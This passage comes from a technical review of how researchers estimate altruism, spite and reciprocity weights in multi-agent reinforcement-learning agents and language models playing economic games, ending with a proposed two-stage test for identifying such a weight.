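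A test of reputation comes closer to Levine's idea. In a game with three agents, a random pair played each round while the third agent watched. Baker replaced one agent with a fixed program that either always cooperated or always defected. The agent being tested only watched until the last round, when it played the program for the first time. It defected much more often if the program had always defected, so it was responding to how the program had treated someone else. But the agent was not shown that this was the last round, and another agent was watching, so it still had an incentive to protect its reputation. Baker could remove that incentive by showing agents, throughout training, how many rounds were left.

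The agents also formed teams. In one game, five agents each chose a partner or sat out, and two agents that chose each other earned 2 points each. Selfish agents formed no pairs, while Baker's agents formed pairs that usually lasted for the whole game. In a simulated world with enough food for only two of its three agents, two often kept the third away from the food, and a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in a game. Neither result requires regard for a teammate or spite towards the outsider, because a stable partnership earns more points and excluding the third agent leaves more food for the other two.

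In Clean Up and Harvest, random weights produced cooperation whether or not the agents were uncertain about the weights, so those results provide little evidence about reciprocity. Baker used only positive weights in the published experiments. Reputations emerged much more reliably in later trials with negative weights, but Baker gives no figures for those trials.

### Gifts based on an inferred relationship

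Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, had agents work out how friendly each partner was and share their rewards accordingly. Their method, LASE, has each agent estimate Q, the total future payoff it can expect given what everyone has just done. The agent also predicts how likely a partner was to take each possible action, using a network that guesses what the partner can see. It then calculates what Q would have been on average over those actions, and gives the partner this share of its reward:

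(actual Q − average Q) / [(n − 1) × (highest Q − lowest Q)]

Here n is the number of agents, and the highest and lowest Q are for the partner's actions that are best and worst for the agent. If the result is negative, the gift is zero. Each agent then learns from the sum of the reward it has kept and the gifts it has received.

With two players and two actions, the gift when the partner cooperates is 1 − p, where p is the probability the agent had given to its cooperating. A partner that cooperates when the agent gave it a 10 per cent chance of doing so receives 90 per cent of the agent's reward, and one the agent was certain would cooperate receives nothing. LASE therefore measures how much more helpful a partner was than the agent expected, which is only loosely related to the partner's disposition. Levine's formula, by contrast, gives the most weight to people who are reliably kind.

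The gift also works in the opposite direction from an altruism weight, because it makes the partner care about the agent's payoff rather than the agent about the partner's. Suppose an agent judges a partner friendly and starts giving it 20 per cent of its reward, while the partner gives nothing back. The partner's reward now includes a fifth of the agent's payoff, so the partner's β rises from 0 to 0.2, while the agent's own β stays at 0. Kong and colleagues describe gifts as a direct form of opponent shaping.

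LASE works well for getting agents to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93 per cent of the time, while ordinary selfish learners settled on defection. Agents trained with LOLA also reached high total rewards, but more slowly and less steadily. In a four-player game of Clean Up, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples, but the other three gave it the largest gifts. After gifts, the rewards had an equality score of about 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward.

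In Clean Up, a LASE agent also gave more to a program that always cleaned than to one that always collected apples. When the other three players were selfish learners, its gifts led one of them to start cleaning. In the same position, an agent trained on the group's total reward did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

A LASE agent can stop rewarding a hostile partner, but it cannot put a negative weight on that partner's reward. Later methods have not filled this gap. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) trains an agent against a partner that learns the best reply to it, so kindness is again a way to earn more. The agents that Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose trained in 2026 use one fixed formula for every partner. Nobody appears to have tested any of these kinds of agent in a round they knew was the last, with partners that had different records.

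### Retaliation and forgiveness in language models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator 0. Against an opponent that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 cooperated in that round and defected in the other nine.

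GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again after a single defection looks like a grudge, but it also earned GPT-4 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by going back to cooperating. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, including the first, as a selfish player would.

GPT-4 began to cooperate again when told that the other player could make mistakes. Levine's model predicts something similar, since an accidental defection reveals little about a player's disposition. But mentioning mistakes may simply have prompted GPT-4 to follow the norm of forgiving them.

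GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round, or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of another round, so it was not calculating whether punishment would benefit it later. This rules out one explanation for its retaliation but does not support λ, because a habit of answering defection with defection would be equally unaffected by the chance of future rounds.

Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, reports a more forgiving style. The models tended not to defect first, retaliated when provoked and were generous afterwards. When an opponent changed strategy mid-game, they adjusted within a few rounds. Strategies that do well in repeated games also behave this way, so it is impossible to tell from this behavior whether the models had regard for their partners or were only playing well.

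An agent with λ has to infer what its partner is like, and some models can clearly do this. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that looked zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 adjusted its reasoning to each program and did better than people. But the game is zero-sum, so a player with any weight below 1 on its opponent's payoff would want to make the same moves.

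### Changing what a model knows about its partner

If models cooperated only to be treated well later, they should cooperate less when their partners keep changing. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation did drop, from 56.1 per cent with a fixed partner to 28.5 per cent when partners were shuffled. Among the models, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent, and Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions.

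Strategic reciprocity explains these models' behavior poorly, but that isn't evidence for λ. Qwen cooperated regardless of what its partners did, which a constant altruism weight or a habit would explain better.

People also play differently depending on whether their partner is human. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) paired people with a chatbot or another person in a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. When players could exchange messages in every round, the most common strategy was tit for tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the chatbot. The chatbot behaved much the same in every condition.

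Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, varied what models were told about their partner's identity. Two models played 20 rounds of a public-goods game. Each received 10 points a round, and each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player, so contributing requires a β of at least 1/4. The prompt described the partner either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the same model. It also included an instruction to put collective welfare first, an instruction to put the model's own payoff first, or neither.

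When both players had the collective prompt, believing that they faced themselves lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points a round. When both had the selfish prompt, it raised contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points. One sentence in the paper says that contributions also fell in the selfish case, but the table shows increases. When both had neutral prompts, no model's contributions changed by more than about half a point.

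Regard for one's own kind should not switch between positive and negative when the instructions change. The selfish models may instead have reasoned that a copy would do whatever they did. A player who expects its partner to match its contributions gets back 1.6 points for each point it puts in, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. Claude Sonnet 4 also sometimes took the repeated reminders of its partner's name as a hint that the game was competitive. When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and stopped asking for reasoning, the differences mostly shrank to less than a point and some reversed.

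### Last rounds and single encounters

The best last-round evidence comes from Affonso, whose models knew their games would end after ten rounds. The table shows how often four of them cooperated right after an opponent cooperated, right after an opponent defected, and in the last round.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Last round, all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
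| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |

The Gemini models are a clear case of strategic reciprocity, since they repaid cooperation only while it could earn them more.

The Claude models may have kept reciprocating through the last round. If Opus 4.6 followed the same rule in that round as before, and about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in the ninth, it would cooperate 57 per cent of the time. That share of cooperating opponents is plausible because they were fixed strategies, some cooperative and some hostile. But Affonso's last-round figures combine all opponents and several games, so they do not show whether Opus cooperated mainly with the cooperative ones. Another researcher could check this using the individual choices, which are public.

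In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who expects the other to cooperate will also cooperate only if β, the weight on the other's payoff, is above 2/3. Levine's altruists, with a disposition of 0.29 and a λ of 0.45, would reach a weight of only 0.51 even towards the kindest possible partner. A model that reciprocates in the last round of this game is therefore either much more altruistic than the people Levine studied or following a rule that ignores the size of the payoffs.

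A constant weight between 1/4 and 2/3 turns this version into Chicken, so it would produce the reverse pattern, with more cooperation after a defection than after cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B showed this pattern weakly across Affonso's games, cooperating 22.2 per cent of the time after a defection and 14.3 per cent after cooperation. Affonso knows of no strategy or rule of thumb that matches it. Constant, moderate altruism is one possible explanation, but a model that cooperates so rarely may just be choosing erratically.

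One-shot games have no future rounds, and the strongest evidence from them comes from Li and Shirado's experiments. GPT-4o nearly always cooperated with strangers, which requires a β of at least 1/2. It also nearly always gave up points to punish players who had taken points from someone else, which requires a β below −1/5. Nobody had harmed GPT-4o, so personal retaliation cannot explain the punishment. A player's bad record seems to have turned GPT-4o's regard for that player negative.

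Levine's formula can only just produce a swing this large. It requires λ to be above 0.54, compared with his estimate of 0.45 for people, and GPT-4o to expect strangers to have a disposition of at least 0.4. The two weights also come from differently worded games, and Li and Shirado did not let the models punish someone who had done nothing wrong, so we cannot tell how much of the punishment was due to the other player's record.

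These choices also do not distinguish λ from imitation. Human writing is full of people who share with strangers and approve of punishing thieves, and a model could reproduce both without weighing anyone's payoff. GPT-4o also reacted far more strongly to theft from a third party than to stinginess towards itself. This could be because the two acts reveal different things about a person, or because GPT-4o follows a rule to punish stealing but not stinginess.

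No published result yet separates λ from both strategy and imitation. An experimenter could come closer by showing a model its partner's past choices as bare numbers, without words such as "took" or "unfair". The experimenter would then offer it the last-round choice described above, varying how much of its own payoff it must give up to help or harm the partner. A model with λ would have a maximum amount it would give up, and that maximum would change smoothly with the partner's record. A model that had only learned to punish thieves would not show this pattern. One that had learned people's reactions in enough detail might, and the experimenter could not tell from its choices alone whether it was copying them.

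## Whether one fitted weight predicts behaviour in another game

Levine's best evidence for his model came from estimating dispositions in ultimatum bargaining and using them to predict how other people would play the centipede game. A few researchers have tried something similar with AI agents. The parameters they fit in one game usually help predict play in the next, but they fit several parameters rather than a single weight. A language model's weight on its partner's payoff can also disappear when a simple choice becomes a game.

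### What else could produce a helpful act

Abels and colleagues point out that cooperation may come from concern for a partner, from expected repayment or from a wrong belief about what the partner will do, while apparent selfishness may come from short planning. One of their two-player public-goods games shows how these causes can be confused. Suppose each token an agent contributes returns 0.6 to the agent and 0.8 to its partner. In a single round, contributing a token loses the agent 0.4 and is worthwhile only if β is above 1/2.

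If the partner copies the agent's previous contribution, a token contributed now loses the agent 0.4 and brings back 0.8 in the next round, so a selfish agent that plans ahead contributes in every round but the last. It may do the same with a partner that never copies, if it wrongly believes the partner does. A selfish agent that considers only the current round keeps its tokens with either partner. An agent that picks a number from 0 to 10 at random contributes five tokens on average.

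Random variation also hides the weight of an agent that does care. Researchers usually assume that an agent chooses an option more often the greater its advantage in utility:

log odds of helping = precision × (β × partner's gain − own loss)

Precision measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to bring its partner 4 in 73 per cent of trials, which is log odds of 1. A β of 0.5 with a precision of 1 fits this result, and so does a β of 0.35 with a precision of 2.5. To tell the two fits apart, the experimenter has to change the ratio of the partner's gain to the agent's loss. If the partner gains only 2 points, the first fit predicts that the agent will help half of the time, and the second predicts 32 per cent.

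### When the observer doesn't know what agents want

In these examples the observer knows the payoffs. Outside a designed game, an observer often has to infer what each agent wants for itself as well as its weight on others. Researchers call the inference of rewards from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each agent acts on

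own intrinsic reward + β × sum of the others' intrinsic rewards

The intrinsic reward is what an agent itself gets from events, so it takes the place of the payoff. They write β as λ/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents in the group, so λ is a weight on the average of the others' rewards. This λ is a fixed trait, like Levine's disposition, and is unrelated to his reciprocity parameter, which he also called λ. If every agent has a λ of −1, β is −1/(n − 1), the weight Schaffer derived for small populations, and the group's rewards always add up to zero.

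Watching a single group leaves much of this ambiguous. Suppose a cook fills a pot and empties it one step later to serve the soup. An observer could assume that the cook values filling the pot at 9 points and emptying it at −10. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 10 points on the next step is worth −9 now, so the two values cancel and the cook behaves as it would if both were zero. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this kind of ambiguity remains even if the observer knows every agent's β.

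Altruism adds to the difficulty because an agent's behaviour with one partner can also have a selfish explanation. A cook may keep out of the way of a partner delivering soup because it gives weight to the partner's reward, or because it prefers a clear kitchen. Pairing the cook with a second partner who gains nothing from deliveries can distinguish the two, because only a preference for a clear kitchen would still give it a reason to make way.

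Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a theorem based on this idea for n + 1 agents who play in groups of n, with each agent appearing in two groups. If an agent's partners in the two groups behave differently enough that the agent's own actions have different consequences, the observer can work out every β exactly and every intrinsic reward up to an added constant. Three groups can be enough, but a second partner who behaves identically to the first adds no information.

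The proof assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and that each has the same weight towards everybody. The second assumption fails in Levine's model, where a player's weight depends on whom they face. Changing the group would therefore change the weight that the observer is trying to measure.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two methods on simulated agents. The direct method assumes that the agents are in equilibrium, apart from random variation, and looks for rewards that make the observed actions likely. The policy-based method first estimates how each agent behaves, then looks for rewards under which that behaviour is close to a best response. They gave each method the same amount of play, from either one group of agents or several. The table gives the squared error in the estimated altruism level, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

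| Test and method | One group | Several groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random three-player games, policy-based | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Random three-player games, direct | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| Simulated kitchen, policy-based | 0.076 | 0.008 |

In the random games, using data from several groups cut the policy-based method's error by more than 90%. The direct method improved much less, perhaps because its assumption about equilibrium was true of these agents and already ruled out many wrong answers. It was less reliable in games with four players. Two earlier methods, which used data from only one group, scored 0.86 and 3.31.

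The kitchen was based on the video game Overcooked. Three chefs worked in pairs, and each had a β between −0.25 and 0. One got its intrinsic reward from delivering soup, one from cooking it and one from both. The researchers used the inferred rewards to build a new partner with any weight they chose, and compared it with a partner built from the true rewards. With observations of all three pairs, the policy-based method produced a partner that affected a chef's payoff almost exactly as the true-reward partner did, at every weight from hostile to altruistic. The error was 0.03, against 0.33 with observations of one pair. With one of the earlier methods, raising the partner's intended altruism did not increase the chef's payoff and sometimes reduced it, because the method had inferred the chef's reward incorrectly.

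The estimates of the chefs' own weights may be less precise than they look. If random guesses range over all the levels the method allowed, from −5 to 5, an error of 0.008 means a typical miss of about 0.26. That is as wide as the range the researchers drew the chefs' weights from, so the estimates may show that the chefs were nearly selfish but not which ones were spiteful.

The researchers gave all these agents a fixed weight. An observer can evidently recover such a weight, but a trained language model may not have one.

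### A weight that disappears in games

Abels and colleagues looked for a weight that predicts behaviour across games in three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model completed 15 sets of simple choices, including some about dividing money that came from the study by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk. Each also played three social dilemmas of one to five rounds against a program whose rule was given in the prompt. The dilemmas were a public-goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared-stock game. In the collective-risk game, players may lose part of what they keep unless they contribute enough between them. In the shared-stock game, they draw on a resource that collapses if it runs too low. Each game had 500 versions, with different prices, starting scores and partners.

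The researchers fitted the same formula to both kinds of choice:

utility = m × [(1 − v) × own payoff + v × partner's payoff] − q × gap between payoffs + w × environmental benefit

v is the weight on the partner's money as a share of the total weight on both players' money. If the gap and the environment don't matter, β is v/(1 − v). The researchers also estimated the model's precision, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it considers only the current round, its tendency to repeat its last move and how often it chooses purely at random.

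With no instructions about what to value, all three models weighted the two players' money about equally in the simple choices (β of about 1). In all three games, v and β were both close to 0.

The models had many chances to show a β of 1. If points are worth the same to both players, the threshold β for contributing in the last round of the public-goods game ranged from about 0.03 to 0.9 across versions. A model with a β of 1 would have contributed in all of them, unless contributing harmed the environment. Poor planning doesn't explain the difference either, because in every game the models earned more for themselves than their simple choices predicted even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

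The disclosed rule may have made the partner look like a machine with no interests of its own. An experimenter could check this by describing the partner as a person and keeping the rule the same.

The study could not have found general spite, because v cannot fall below 0. The formula does allow a preference for unequal payoffs, but with odd effects. One of the researchers' personas valued its own money and a larger gap between the players' payoffs equally. When such a player is ahead, its β is −1/2. When it is behind, each point it gains also narrows the gap by a point. These two effects cancel out, so it wants only to make its partner richer.

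The researchers used 24 personas, each a short description of what the model should care about. Fitted preferences correlated closely with these instructions, at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public-goods game, 0.87 in the shared-stock game and 0.83 in the simple choices. The match was closest for extreme instructions. In the games, models told to ignore their partner's money had an average v of 0.05, and those told to value only their partner's money had an average of 0.93. But personas meant to put a third and a half of their total weight on money had nearly the same fitted weights, 0.47 and 0.48. A persona told to care only about the environment put 0.99 of its weight there in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the shared-stock game.

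### From one dilemma to another

Parameters fitted in one game predicted behaviour in another fairly well. Abels and colleagues applied all the preference and decision-making parameters they had fitted in one game to another without adjustment. They compared the result with an ideal player that acted perfectly on the persona's intended preferences.

In most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk game, the transferred estimates predicted the model's actual choice at least as often as the ideal player did. They did slightly worse than the ideal player at predicting Qwen in the shared-stock game, and at predicting Muse's public-goods contributions from its shared-stock play. For all three models and all six accuracy measures, estimates from the collective-risk game predicted behaviour in each of the other two games better than estimates from the remaining game did. Abels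 and colleagues suggest that the collective-risk game has something in common with both of the others, since contributing carries an immediate loss but can also prevent a shared one.

These results are better evidence of consistent behaviour than of a β that carries over. The same persona appeared in the prompt for both games, so a model that followed its instructions each time would look consistent without having any lasting preference. Habits such as repeating the last move also transferred. On some measures the ideal player was an easy baseline to beat, because it gives almost no probability to any action except the one it considers best.

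A stricter test would drop the persona, transfer only β, and compare its predictions with those made by setting β to zero. These models would be poorly suited to that test because their weights were near zero in all three games without a persona.

### People need more than one number

Predicting a person's play in a new game also takes more than an altruism weight. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 to act as a person with, for example, altruism of 2 out of 5 and risk aversion of 4 out of 5, and recorded its choices in ten roles from economic games. They then matched each real person to the profile whose choices were most similar. For people who had played at least five roles, they left out one game at a time, fitted a profile to the others and used it to predict the missing choice.

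The profiles' errors were 1.11 times as large as those of a statistical model trained on other people's choices in the missing game. Using a randomly chosen person's choice as the prediction gave errors 1.43 times as large. The figure of 1.11 somewhat understates the profiles' errors, because it uses the number of traits that worked best in each game.

Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were the three traits that best reproduced the range of human play across all ten roles. Altruism mattered mainly in roles where one player's choice affected another's payoff. For 448 of the 1,734 people, even the best profile was off by an average of more than 10 per cent of the range of possible choices. The labels also depend on how GPT-4.1 interprets words such as "trust", so they may not describe people's real motives. Still, the result is a good reason to measure an AI agent's attitude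 to risk and its planning along with β, and to check how much β improves the predictions.

### Wording, order and irrelevant options

A weight is unlikely to predict play in a new game if it changes when the experimenter rewords the old one. Buchanan and Foster studied this problem for financial risk by having twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models always favoured an investment with both a higher return and a lower risk. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86 to 100 per cent of cases.

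The strength of these preferences was much less stable. Adding a third investment that is worse than the other two should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. For a single comparison, a score of 0.12 means the odds changed about fifteenfold.

An option's position in the list mattered most when the options were close in value. In seven open models, position decided none of the choices when one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, 14 per cent when one had the higher return and the other the lower risk, and 42 per cent when the investments were designed to be equally attractive.

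This matters for β because an experimenter estimates the weight by finding the most points an agent will give up to help, and at that limit the two options are equally attractive. Suppose an agent with a β of 0.25 and a precision of 2 can give its partner 4 points. It should stop helping once this takes more than 1 point of its own. If being listed first adds 1 to an option's log odds, and being listed second subtracts 1, the agent gives up as much as 1.5 points when helping is listed first but only 0.5 when it is listed second. The fitted β is 0.375 in the first order and 0.125 in the second. Buchanan and Foster presented each choice in both orders and averaged the results, which would give the correct 0.25 here.

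Averaging over order does not remove the effect of wording. The table shows four models' estimated risk aversion, in thousandths, under three versions of the prompt. The second column, the equivalent of precision, shows how strongly each model's log odds responded to its utility under the original wording.

| Model | Response | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
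| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.63 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

The estimates changed most in the two models that responded least. Risk aversion is the model's response to risk divided by its response to return, so the estimate becomes unstable when the response to return is small. β has the same problem, because it is the response to the partner's payoff divided by the response to the agent's own. A model that responds little to its own points could therefore show a large altruism weight under one wording and a large spite weight under another.

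Reasoning before answering made the effect of position larger in the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way. It raised estimated risk aversion in two of the models and lowered it in the other two.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk aversion of 0.1 thousandths and another towards 4.5, and the estimates from new choices were 0.087 and 4.56. They also trained the copies to ignore the order of the options, and the effect of order almost disappeared. If the same training works for β, an experimenter could check a test of altruism or spite by running it on a model with a known weight.

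### A test that would identify a weight

In a convincing test, the experimenter would fit β to simple choices and then check whether the fitted value predicts choices in different games.

The first stage could extend the proposed test for acquired spite, in which an agent gives up points to help or harm a recipient who makes no move and whom it will never meet again. The experimenter would add more ratios of points given up to points of help or harm, several wordings of the instructions, and choices in which the agent starts with more or fewer points than the recipient.

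After a first set of widely spaced prices, most choices should be near the price at which the agent switches, because choices there are the most informative about β. If the agent's precision is 1 and the recipient would gain 10 points, 100 such choices give β a standard error of about 0.02. With a precision of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.2, which is too large to tell mild altruism from mild spite.

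The recipients should also vary, and include strangers, copies of the agent, and players with a record of treating others well or badly. If the weight changes with the recipient's record, the experimenter should fit a reciprocity parameter as well as a disposition. In some choices, the rules would discard the recipient's points. An agent that gives just as readily in those choices is not responding to anyone's payoff.

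Varying the group size shows whether the weight β applies to the sum or the average of the others' payoffs. Suppose an agent with a β of 0.2 can give up 1 point to give every other member 3. If β applies to the sum, the agent refuses in a pair, where the other member's gain is worth 0.6 to it, but accepts in a group of four, where the others' total gain is worth 1.8. If β applies to the average, the agent refuses in both, because the gain is worth 0.6 in each.

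Before the second stage, the experimenter would write down what the fitted weight implies for each new game. The table shows example predictions for three possible weights and for an agent that always picks the kinder option. Every game lasts one round, and a random draw sets the split in the third game, so nobody has provoked the agent.

| New game | Threshold | β = 0.3 | β = 0 | β = −0.3 | Always kind |
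|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players; each token contributed returns 0.75 to everyone | 1/9 | Contributes | Keeps | Keeps | Contributes |
| Two players; each token contributed returns 1.1 to both | −1/11 | Contributes | Contributes | Keeps | Contributes |
| Accept 2 while the other gets 8, or refuse and leave both with nothing | −1/4 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Give up 4 so that the other gains 10 | 0.4 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Gives |

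The written predictions should be probabilities based on the fitted precision, because an agent close to a threshold will sometimes choose either way. The experimenter should also choose rival predictions in advance, including ones based on a β of zero, on the agent's overall rate of helping in the first stage, and on a formula with separate weights for being ahead and behind. A statistical model trained on other agents' play in the new games, like the one Jackson and colleagues used for people, would show how much better the predictions could have been.

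The prompts in both stages should leave out personas and other instructions about what to value. The experimenter should also run the whole test on copies of the model fine-tuned to have a β of 0.3 or −0.3. If the test cannot recover those weights, its failure to find one in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model has none. If it can, and the ordinary model's β predicts its choices at new exchange rates between its own points and the other player's but not in the new games, then that β describes only how the model divides points.
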